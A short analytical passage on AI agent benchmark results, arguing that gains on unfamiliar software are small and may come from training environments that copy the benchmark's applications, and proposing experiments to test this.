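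The capability figures are also weaker than the benchmark suggests. With 1,000 tasks in each quarter, the two-point gain on unfamiliar software could be chance, but a true ten-point gain is very unlikely. The computer-use horizon grew 1.67-fold and the software horizon 1.78-fold, so the gap between them didn't shrink.

The most reasonable conclusion is that replicas became cheaper and agents improved mainly on software like the replicas. Two further experiments would help explain why. First, the developer could retrain the model without copies of the benchmark's applications. If most of the ten-point gain disappeared, those copies probably caused it. Second, the developer could train only on tasks that passed the audit. If the score on unfamiliar software then rose, faulty tasks had been limiting the agent. If it didn't, the new tasks may be too similar to the old ones, or a shortage of environments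 may no longer be the main limit.

Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. A model released this quarter may have trained on environments from two quarters ago, so an increase in supply might not show up in results until models are released in the summer.
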